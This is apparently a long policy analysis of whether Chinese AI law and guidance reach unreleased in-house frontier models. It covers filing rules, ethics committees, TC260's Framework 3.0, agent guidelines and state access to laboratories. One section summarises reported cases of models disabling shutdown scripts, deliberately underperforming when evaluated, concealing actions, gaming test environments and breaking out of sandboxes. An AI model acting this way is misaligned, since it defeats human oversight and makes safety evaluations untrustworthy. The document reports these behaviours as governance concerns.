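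The 31 risks do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, the dangers that California's SB 53 addresses. TC260 covers some of these in a separate guidance framework. If China extended this assessment to unreleased models, it would therefore mostly test whether those models were politically reliable. CSET's translators also doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese companies.

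According to Qian, filing usually takes two to five months for a company's own model and two to three months for an app that uses an existing one. Beijing's city government says it has cut its average to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). These waits are long in a race where people measure the American lead in months, so a later comparison of the two countries has to consider whether they have slowed Chinese developers. But a company must finish training a model before submitting it, and while it waits, its own researchers can use the model even though it can't offer the model to the Chinese public.

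By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies filed more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The totals are a poor measure of how many frontier models China has. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that they don't equal the number of models or companies, and some filings exist partly because local governments pay for them. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, Qian found, and dozens of cities offer one-off payments of at least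 half a million yuan.

### What officials learn about a model

Article 19 requires companies that offer a public service to cooperate with inspections, explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and give technical and data support. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. Under the assessment standard, a checker should read training records, technical documents and security audits, and interview the person responsible for intellectual property. California has no comparable right to examine the evidence behind a company's summary.

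The system is much weaker at tracking changes to a model. Qian found that the published registry lists a developer's whole family of models as one entry. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share the company's original "DeepSeek" filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released many new versions during 2025, but the registry shows only three entries for them, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. A separate filing for synthetic-media algorithms was meant to capture updates, but only a few developers refiled. Qian worked from public records, so the CAC may know more than she could see. The standard does tell companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update and to keep the results, which a regulator could request. Still, the timing problem that Kwon and Casper found in Western rules exists in China even for products that millions of people use.

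Article 19 probably doesn't extend to a model that a company keeps in-house. It applies to "providers" and to inspections of generative AI services, and Article 2 exempts anything a company hasn't offered to the public. A company with a popular chatbot and a better model in its laboratory could argue that inspectors may ask only about the chatbot. But it might not want to make that argument to the CAC, which will decide on its next launch. This leverage comes from the CAC's role in launches, not from any power the Measures give it over research.

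### What officials can stop, and what a breach costs

The CAC can keep a service off the Chinese market, which no American official can do under the voluntary federal testing scheme. Chinese developers therefore face heavier rules on launches than American developers do. China already has something like a pre-launch test, so opponents of an American one can't correctly argue that China has no equivalent.

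Penalties for breaking the Measures are fairly mild on paper. Article 21 refers to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which carry their own penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, publicise criticism or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out that the final version dropped the April draft's fines and its power to end a company's generative AI service permanently. Conduct that amounts to a crime can still lead to criminal liability.

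Enforcement has been less gentle. Two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, telling their developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), also from Han Kun, quotes the store's notice, which cited earlier rules on synthetic media. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits &amp; Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Under Article 20, the CAC can also arrange for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules.

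These rules all apply to products. A suspension order takes a chatbot away from its users, but the model stays on the company's servers, and the Measures don't stop its researchers from using it. The company would lose revenue, and perhaps the user data that helps it improve. The release ban that Kwon and Casper suggest for mishandled in-house models would work similarly, but China imposes its sanction for what a service does in public.

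### Human-like services

The newest major release rules also begin when a service is offered to the public. In April 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued measures on "human-like interaction services", such as AI companions and virtual partners, which took effect on 15 July. They apply to anyone who offers the public in China sustained emotional interaction that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Han Kun (2026) explains that ordinary customer service bots, question-answering tools and work assistants are outside the rules because they involve no such interaction. A coding agent used only by a laboratory's engineers would be outside them for the same reason, and also because the public can't use it.

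Providers must assess an AI companion service's safety and report to the provincial cyberspace office when they launch it or add human-like features, when new technology changes it substantially, when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, or when it may threaten national security or the public interest. The trigger for substantial changes improves on the 2023 system, under which an old filing can cover a new version. A similar trigger for in-house models would address one of the main complaints about SB 53, but China has applied it only to companions.

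Several companies withdrew products that people were using rather than operate them under the new rules. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its custom personas in June. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Alibaba's Qwen scheduled its human-like agents to close on 10 July and further agent features on 15 July. It adds that ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, was also due to withdraw features on 15 July. NetEase Cloud Music announced it would close its companion app Miaoshi, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China*. Sacks describes some withdrawals as going beyond what the rules demanded.

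The rules may not fully explain the shutdowns. Doubao told users that it was making a "product adjustment", and *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. ByteDance also stayed in the market. Its notice sent users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. One human-like service was among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October. The episode is good evidence that Chinese release rules can change what large companies sell within weeks, though the companies lost little that they needed to build better models.

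### How release rules affect work inside the laboratory

A company that intends to file a model has to prepare long before it finishes training. Articles 7 and 8 of the Interim Measures require providers to use lawful data and lawful foundation models, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information, and give data labelers clear rules. Under the more specific assessment standard, the company must sample each source, such as a website, before collecting data from it, and can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection, then filters all the data. Assessors later check at least a tenth of the sampling records. A developer can't honestly produce these records afterward, so it needs to have the process in place when it gathers the data.

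This probably affects in-house models too. Training a frontier model from scratch costs too much for a company to do it separately for staff and customers, so a Chinese laboratory's internal and public models are likely to share data filtered with the CAC in mind. The effect on safety is hard to judge because the filters target subversion, obscenity and discrimination. They are not designed to remove instructions for making a pathogen, though some might.

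The assessment standard for general chatbots lets a company train on conversations if users have authorised it and can easily opt out, in no more than four clicks. The rules on human-like services require separate consent before companies train on users' interaction data, which Han Kun expects to force changes at companies that relied on opt-outs. If this requirement follows the data, it would apply even when the resulting model never left the company.

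A company can more easily limit alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends, to the public version of a model. The standard requires developers to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of quality during training, and suggests fine-tuning on specially labelled safety data. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must also correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter. But fine-tuning comes late in development, so a company could save a copy of the model from before that stage for its researchers, who may prefer one that refuses less. The Measures don't forbid this, and the assessor tests the version the company submits.

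A few of the standard's requirements would make in-house work safer, whatever their original purpose. Providers have to audit the code and software frameworks they develop with, check models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), and separate the computers that train models from those that run them, to prevent leaks and improper access. These requirements address concerns about scheming and stolen weights more directly than anything else in the filing system. But they apply to companies as providers of services, and an assessor would look for the records of the model under review. A laboratory might apply the same practices to all its models because that is simpler, but it might not.

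The filing rules affect in-house work only if a company plans to release something in China. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would not have to prepare a filing for it, and a company with no public products would not face even indirect pressure. Qian notes that the registry also excludes overseas operations, internal corporate use, and non-public research such as military work. A Chinese company could therefore offer a model only to foreign customers without ever filing it.

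The rules are less clear for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Measures regulate services and do not mention publishing weights. Qian's data show that the registry includes companies that install someone else's open-weight model and offer it to the Chinese public. On the wording alone, if a developer posted a model's weights on a foreign website and ran no service itself, the duty to file or register would fall on whoever in China built a public service with them.

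## Chinese rules and guidance for research and development

The filing rules leave a laboratory free to use its own unreleased models, but several other Chinese instruments deal directly with research and development. Some bind companies now, some are recommendations, and officials have only announced the rest, so their number means little.

| Instrument | Legal force | When it applies | Penalty of its own |
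|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures (2023) | Binding | Before sensitive research starts | None, but other laws supply some |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI article (2026) | Binding, but addressed to the state | Not tied to any company activity | None |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official policy | Development and use of agents | None reported |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Recommendation | From design to retirement | None |
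| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | In preparation | Not settled | None announced |
| National standard for agent safety | In drafting, to be mandatory | Not settled | Not settled |
| Life-cycle legislation | Planned | Development through operation | Not settled |

### Ethics committees inside companies

The Chinese rules that come closest to governing work inside a laboratory are the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), which were not written mainly for AI. The science ministry and nine other bodies issued them in 2023, and they took effect that December. The Measures make universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies responsible for reviewing their own research. An organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas.

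A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, people trained in ethics or law, and someone from outside the organisation. It normally has 30 days to approve a project, ask for changes or reject it. Researchers who go ahead without a required approval break the rules, even if their work never reaches the public.

Seven kinds of research on an attached list need a second review by outside experts. The list includes work on human embryos and the synthesis of new species, and three of its entries cover computing: systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithmic models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. A local or industry authority convenes a panel of at least five experts, and members of the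 company's own committee can't sit on it.

This requirement is stronger on paper than anything in the American state laws, because the duty begins with research, the authorities choose the second set of reviewers, and a refusal stops the project. Its weakness is that the list may not cover a frontier model that stays in-house. The entry on public opinion resembles the test for filing, which almost any public chatbot meets, but a model that only writes code for its developer's engineers can't mobilise the public. The entry on autonomous systems seems more likely to apply, but it is limited to risky settings, and a company could argue that its own computing cluster isn't one. A laboratory therefore has a decent case that an in-house research model doesn't need review by outside experts. Its own committee would still have to review the work if the company accepted that the research was sensitive,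 but the company largely makes that judgement itself.

The committees resemble the internal boards that Stix and colleagues proposed for in-house use, and share the limitation that the company appoints their members. Because the committees review projects, they would not necessarily look again when engineers changed an approved model, although the Measures call for follow-up reviews, normally at least once a year.

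The two reviews could take about 60 days if done one after the other, but a company can apply while it is still collecting data, so they might add almost no delay. The Measures also waive the second review where officials already check ethics as part of an administrative approval.

The Measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws. Under the Science and Technology Progress Law, authorities can order a correction, end publicly funded work, recover the money and temporarily bar an offender from state research programmes. These sanctions would hurt a university more than a company that pays for its own computing. Committees don't routinely publish their decisions, so outsiders would normally hear of a violation at an AI company only if officials announced it. The lack of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence of whether AI companies comply.

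In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft ethics measures specifically for AI. The draft covered AI research and technology development that might endanger health, human dignity or public order, and it kept the three computing entries on the list for outside review. It also provided for local ethics service centres that could review projects for companies without a capable committee, which would help start-ups more than it would constrain large companies such as Alibaba.

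### The Cybersecurity Law's new article

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI says the state supports basic research and key algorithms, builds up training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article places no duties on companies, such as testing models, reporting on them or giving inspectors access to them. Its main effect on in-house work is probably to give regulators a legal basis for more specific rules.

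The amendments also raised fines for neglecting ordinary network security to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the gravest consequences. These older duties apply to anyone who owns or runs a network, so a laboratory whose poor security led to a huge data leak could be fined whether or not it had released the model involved. The maximum is slightly higher than California's $1 million per violation. But officials can impose it only after a serious failure, so it doesn't give them information about models that have caused no trouble.

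### What Framework 3.0 warns about

TC260, the committee responsible for the standard used in filing assessments, has published a general guide to AI risks every September since 2024. It released the latest version on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, records that the CAC guided TC260's work and that the drafters included a CAC technical centre, research institutes and companies. The CAC's involvement brings the guide closer to an official view. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article on the previous version, describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

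The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating pattern, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will escape human prediction and control. Since developers mostly use unreleased models to build their successors, this is in effect a warning about in-house use.

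A box in the chapter on risks describes three behaviours from industry reports. Some models refused to shut down when a user told them to, and kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better result. Models also exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside. This last behaviour closely matches OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face, although the box names no company. According to the drafters, such behaviour could defeat safety constraints and human intervention, and it casts doubt on whether safety evaluations are valid.

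A second box covers AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, and the danger that they will attack computer networks unprompted. When a model can use the internet, run programs and edit files, strange reasoning can lead directly to a real operation if monitoring and the sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, are weak. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, describes a similar warning about frontier models that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had given on 1 September. Chinese officials were therefore discussing failures inside a laboratory's test environment within weeks of the American incident.

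The language on loss of control has become more concrete each year. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the same Reuters report, compares the earlier documents. The 2024 framework said nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. In 2025 TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. The 2026 version still discusses AI escaping human control, but also describes behaviour that models have already shown.

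TC260's list includes other dangers that exist before a model is launched, such as stolen model weights, hijacked training runs and hidden backdoors in development software. TC260 also criticises closed models because the developer designs the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders can't easily audit them. This criticism was presumably aimed at American companies, but it also applies to any Chinese model that is still in the laboratory.

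The framework lists some risks that an American reader would not consider safety issues. For example, it classifies the export controls of "individual countries" as an inherent safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It also puts innovation first among its aims, while treating risk prevention as both its starting point and its goal. Quoting only its warnings makes it sound more like a call for caution than it is.

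### What it asks of a laboratory

The framework has separate guidelines for research and development, which take up about two pages of the Chinese text, and others for people who build, operate and use applications. TC260 has addressed developers since the first version, which AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* reproduces in English. In that version, TC260 told them to secure the environment in which they train models, to test regularly against goals set in advance, and to write reports that explain any safety problems and how to fix them. A company could do all of this for a model it never intended to release.

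According to a report on the 2026 version by the state media outlet 央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should build safety into the design, development, launch, operation and retirement of their products. In the report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described three layers of assessment, in which the company evaluates itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators carry out spot checks. This would be a stronger system than California's, but TC260 can't give inspectors a legal right to enter a laboratory.

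Chinese regulators also lack some of the tools they would need to check a laboratory's unreleased models. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC technical centre that helped draft the framework, told the same reporters that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data and for backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails.

TC260 introduced principles for grading risks in 2025, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. The 2026 framework grades a system by factors including how intelligent it is and where and how widely people use it, and matches the precautions to the grade. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews, reports five levels.

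These criteria fit in-house models awkwardly. A model better than anything on the market but used by only 300 researchers would score high on intelligence and low on scale, and its setting, an AI laboratory, is not as obviously dangerous as a hospital or a power station. An assessor who gave the three criteria equal weight might rate it below a mediocre chatbot with 50 million users. American state law avoids this problem by counting the computing power used in training, which doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

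The appendix on agents is more useful for a laboratory. It runs to about nine pages, and OhmyNews compares its approach to managing staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its task needs. A person must approve high-risk operations, and when the agent retires, the operator withdraws its credentials and cleans up any processes still running. Under these controls, an agent that runs training experiments overnight couldn't borrow an engineer's login, copy model weights it didn't need, or open an outside connection without a person's approval. The controls address the escapes described in the two boxes, and they would take up little research time unless the company had to ask for approval every few minutes.

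The CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026. Reuters reports that the guidelines call on developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. When a developer uses an agent in-house, the user is its own employee, so the decision stays with the company.

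### Guidance without a penalty

Companies can ignore Framework 3.0 without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework "is not mandatory". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described its contents as recommendations. The CAC-linked report on frontier risks that Samm Sacks cited, also from September, carries no penalties either.

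Wen thinks the framework can still influence companies despite this. In a Chinese transcript of his interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he calls it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, and he expects companies that follow it to win more trust from customers. Neither incentive is strong for in-house work, because customers can't reward precautions on a model they have never heard of, and a regulator needs some occasion to measure the company against the framework.

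A second article on the Korean site OhmyNews, *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, reports that the framework has no compliance deadline, but that the CAC uses it to classify risks in safety assessments and refers to it during filing. This claim calls for some caution because loss of control isn't among the 31 risks in the standard for filing assessments. If the article is right, the CAC may be asking for more than the standard contains, which is plausible given its wide discretion over what to accept. Even then, companies would face this pressure when they wanted to launch something.

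TC260 documents can gain force over time. In February 2024 the committee published a technical document on the security of generative AI services. Jia Kai, a public administration scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote that it wasn't compulsory and that its effect would depend on how regulators, companies and testers used it. He still thought it was an essential first step, because no national body had previously set out what an algorithm safety assessment should contain. By November 2025 its contents had become the basis of the national standard for filing.

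The research guidelines could follow the same path, but a recommended standard for research would be harder to enforce. The filing standard is also formally only recommended, and companies follow it because the CAC won't let them offer a public chatbot without an assessment. Developers need no official approval to let their own engineers use a finished model. For a research standard to have the same effect, the government would have to require an official check before in-house use or make the standard mandatory.

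### The standards in preparation

Reuters reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Under China's Standardisation Law, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Whether this covers an agent that a company builds only for itself depends on how "produce" is interpreted and on the scope the drafters choose. A standard limited to agents on the market would leave the same gap as the filing rules, but one that covered the operation of agents could apply to a laboratory's AI research assistants, with legal force that Framework 3.0 lacks.

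*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July to help build an AI safety benchmark. The centre said that existing frameworks don't meet complex governance needs and that industry needs a standard testing platform to support compliance. The benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

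A company could run this benchmark on any model before using it in-house, but the benchmark mostly covers areas that matter to chatbot users. Chen mentions hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety limits. The plan is to test 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, so the ministry may just be automating that list. If so, a model could do well on the benchmark and still deceive its evaluators or break out of its test environment. The reported notice doesn't require anyone to take the test.

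### The plan for life-cycle legislation

The most ambitious plan came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the commission was speeding up legislation to manage AI models at every stage from development to use. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese article from Báo Mới, gives the fullest account. The legislation would support data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important uses, and set safety standards and ethical guidance for every stage. Officials would review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fitted.

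Wang also said that developers and operators must manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The South Korean broadcaster SBS expects the rules to cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A duty to disclose incidents would be the closest Chinese counterpart to the American state laws, particularly if it included accidents in testing. It would also help foreign governments, which currently have little way of knowing whether Chinese laboratories have had escapes like OpenAI's. Its effect would depend largely on whether "disclose" means telling the public, telling a regulator or warning affected companies, which neither news report makes clear.

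The same announcement promised companies transition periods and detailed guidance to reduce the burden of compliance, as well as regulatory sandboxes in individual sectors, where they could experiment and correct mistakes under official supervision. The NDRC also intends to keep encouraging open AI development under the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Its officials are responsible for both growth and regulation, and the plan seems to reflect both goals. An opponent of American rules could fairly point out that even a strict Chinese law would take effect slowly.

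The legal form is also uncertain. Báo Mới's headline refers to standards but its text describes legislation, and SBS uses both "guidelines" and "legislation" in the same report. A recommended standard would add little to Framework 3.0, while a statute could give officials the power to inspect and punish.

China's record gives some reason to doubt the timing. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no bill reached the legislature in either year. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. By November the NDRC was talking about accelerating the legislation itself. That sounds like progress, but neither account of Wang's remarks gives a date for a draft.

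When a draft appears, its treatment of the exemption in Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which covers organisations that haven't offered a service to the public, will matter more than whether it uses the phrase "whole life cycle". Chinese officials already use such phrases in guidance that companies may ignore. If the drafters keep the exemption, a laboratory could still use its best model in-house without telling anyone. If they drop it, Chinese developers could face a legal duty that begins before release, and the second premise of the race objection would be much weaker.

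## Party and state access to AI companies

China's written rules mostly do not apply to unreleased models, but Chinese officials have never relied only on written rules. People who doubt the race objection often argue that no company in a one-party state could keep a powerful model from the government for long, whatever the Interim Measures exempt. Officials do have several ways to gain access to a company. Some of these reveal a good deal about its work, while others give officials influence without any knowledge of its models.

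### Party organisations and golden shares

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with three or more full members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a private company the branch consists of employees, often with a manager as secretary. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in China's Private Sector*, an unsigned page without references, describes their usual work as political study, checking that content moderation and data handling follow Party directives, and keeping in touch with officials during regulatory campaigns, and says that some take part in business decisions. Industry associations also help to spread Party organizations. CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* describes a Guangzhou alliance that arranged several agreements between private and state-owned members to bring Party officials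 or committees into the private companies' governance.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have Party organisations. The existence of branches at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax is mostly an assumption, but a fair one, since a laboratory that recruits hundreds of graduates from China's best universities will almost certainly employ the three Party members needed for a branch. The founders seem less closely tied to the Party. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by the corporate data vendor WireScreen, identifies seven Party members on a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. The seven are officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

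A Party member on a training team could know more about an in-house model than California's officials will learn from the summaries they receive. But Party branches have no known duty to report how a model behaves in tests, and a branch secretary whose job is political education may not recognise a worrying result. Branches give the Party potential informants inside a laboratory, which is useful to officials who already have a question.

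A golden share is a small state holding, usually about 1%, with rights far beyond its size, such as a board seat or a veto over content. The Carnegie Endowment lists state entities' acquisition of board seats among the measures in the 2020 to 2022 technology crackdown. In 2021 a state investor with links to the CAC took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023. Both holdings are in businesses that distribute news and video, which suggests officials wanted a say over content. A state-appointed director could still ask about AI research, but would first have to know that there was relevant work to ask about.

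No such golden share is publicly known at the independent developers. In August 2026, WireScreen used Chinese company filings to trace the shareholders of five of them to their ultimate owners, and found that the amount of state money varied widely.

| Company | Control | State holding that WireScreen traced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder, with an 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
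| Moonshot | Founder, with 51.8% | 18.1%, through funds and partnerships |
| Z.ai | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | New share register pending | Shanghai state investors, no current percentage |
| MiniMax | Founder, through shares with extra votes | No figure |

DeepSeek's state holding looks most like a golden share, because on the reported terms of the company's June 2026 funding round it is the only outside stake that can vote. Commercial investors took units without votes and agreed not to sell for five years. But the state's 0.28% of the vote can't outvote the founder, who kept the rest, and WireScreen reports no board seat or veto. The state fund may simply have refused terms worse than the law normally gives a shareholder.

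The 18.1% state stake in Moonshot is larger but probably gives officials less access. Eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund to a district asset office, hold it through investment funds, and none of them appears on Moonshot's own share register. An investor in a fund normally receives financial reports from the fund's manager and has no right to question the engineers of a company the fund has invested in. WireScreen itself warns that ownership is not the same as control.

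### Money and computing power

State investors increasingly offer access to computing power, data and industrial partners, according to Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). Moonshot's new shareholders in the spring of 2026 included a Beijing city AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator with large cloud infrastructure. Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, took three rounds of state-backed money within weeks in early 2025, the latest including 300 million yuan (about $41.5 million) from the city government of Chengdu, according to The Manila Times (2025).

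Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so a state company that supplies computing power could slow a project considerably by withdrawing it, even if no customer had ever used the model. Supplying computing power would give the company only a limited view of a laboratory's work, though. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it would need access to the customer's software and logs to know whether the job was training a chatbot or running agents that write the next model's code.

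The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's New National System* forecasts that this dependence will become something closer to public duty. It argues that companies that want state support must align with missions the Party defines, and that firms like DeepSeek will increasingly have to share data and coordinate their research plans with the state. That would give officials much earlier knowledge of what laboratories are building. DeepSeek's June funding round points the other way, however. In May, Cheng reported that the state chip fund was in talks to lead the round. By August, the state's total holding was 0.28%, worth about 1 billion yuan at the valuation DeepSeek was then seeking, and the founder still had control.

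### Laws that compel help

Intelligence and data laws give the state its widest formal access. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn of it secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime, provided the officials have completed an approval process. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the same bodies technical support.

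These duties apply whether or not a company has released anything. Model weights, training records and logs of an agent's activity are all data, so state security officers could demand them from a laboratory with no public products. American federal officials generally need a subpoena or a court order for comparable material, and the company can contest it in public, which a Chinese company has little prospect of doing. Every developer on the mainland is subject to these laws, but it is unknown whether officers have ever used them to obtain an unreleased model, and the duty of secrecy would stop a company from announcing it.

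Anthropic assumes that the Party would get access quickly. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos before an American one did, the Party would have had first access and could have used the model against American infrastructure. Anthropic has a stake in the question, and its example is hypothetical. If it is right, officers who obtained the model would test how well it found vulnerabilities, because they would want it for hacking. They would have no particular reason to ask whether it had concealed its behaviour during evaluations, or whether its developer's staff should be relying on it. First access would make the state the model's most important user. That may worry Americans a good deal, but it may not constrain the developer at all.

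These laws also share AIREA's weakness, since officials must already know what to ask for, and a company compelled to answer a vague question can still give a vague answer.

### Summonses and meetings with leaders

The most common tool is the summons, or *yuetan*, in which officials call in executives, tell them what is wrong and expect them to fix it. Some laws provide for it, including the Cybersecurity Law, which lets provincial and national authorities call in the head of a network operator when they find a serious security risk. Often the law matters less than the same officials' power to decide on the company's next filing.

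In September 2026 the CAC used it on most of China's leading AI developers at once. On 10 September Anthropic published a report alleging that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime had secretly relayed requests through its Claude models to collect the answers as training data. Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating two of them. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that the CAC summoned all seven and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials went to the two companies' offices to interview senior executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. When the news broke, neither company had commented and the CAC had not decided on any penalty.

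This is the closest thing on public record to an inspection of a Chinese frontier laboratory. The officials wanted to know whether customers' prompts containing military, police or corporate information had reached the United States. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million of roughly 190 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek. Alibaba was nevertheless not the focus, apparently because the report's examples of live customer conversations involved the other two. The CAC was evidently more concerned with leaked secrets than with the scale of the copying.

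The timing of the summonses is also evidence of how much officials know. The campaigns that Anthropic described ran from December 2025 to August 2026, and the summonses came after Anthropic, an American company, had published its account. The simplest explanation is that the CAC learned from abroad that seven of the country's most prominent AI companies had been doing this on an enormous scale. It may instead have known for months and tolerated the practice as a way of catching up, until publicity made the data leaks embarrassing.

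Meetings between leaders and founders are a milder form of party and state access to AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and one with Xi Jinping a month later, which Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, also attended. Leaders use these meetings to tell companies what they want, and founders can ask for help, but nobody there examines the companies' models. A founder alarmed by one of his own models could raise it there, and would probably get a faster response than an American executive writing to a state emergency office.

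### What the Ant Group case proves

Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma controlled, is a powerful example for those who regard party and state access to companies as oversight. In October 2020 Ma criticised financial regulation in a speech. On 2 November regulators summoned him and two executives, and published draft rules for online lending the same day. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. The exchange cited its listing rules, but the lending rules that supposedly changed Ant's prospects were still a draft. The Diplomat wrote that regulators crushed the sale while Ma "in effect went into hiding". Officials then made Ant reorganise itself as a financial holding company. Ma gave up control in 2023, and regulators fined the company about 7.1 billion yuan (nearly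 $1 billion) that July.

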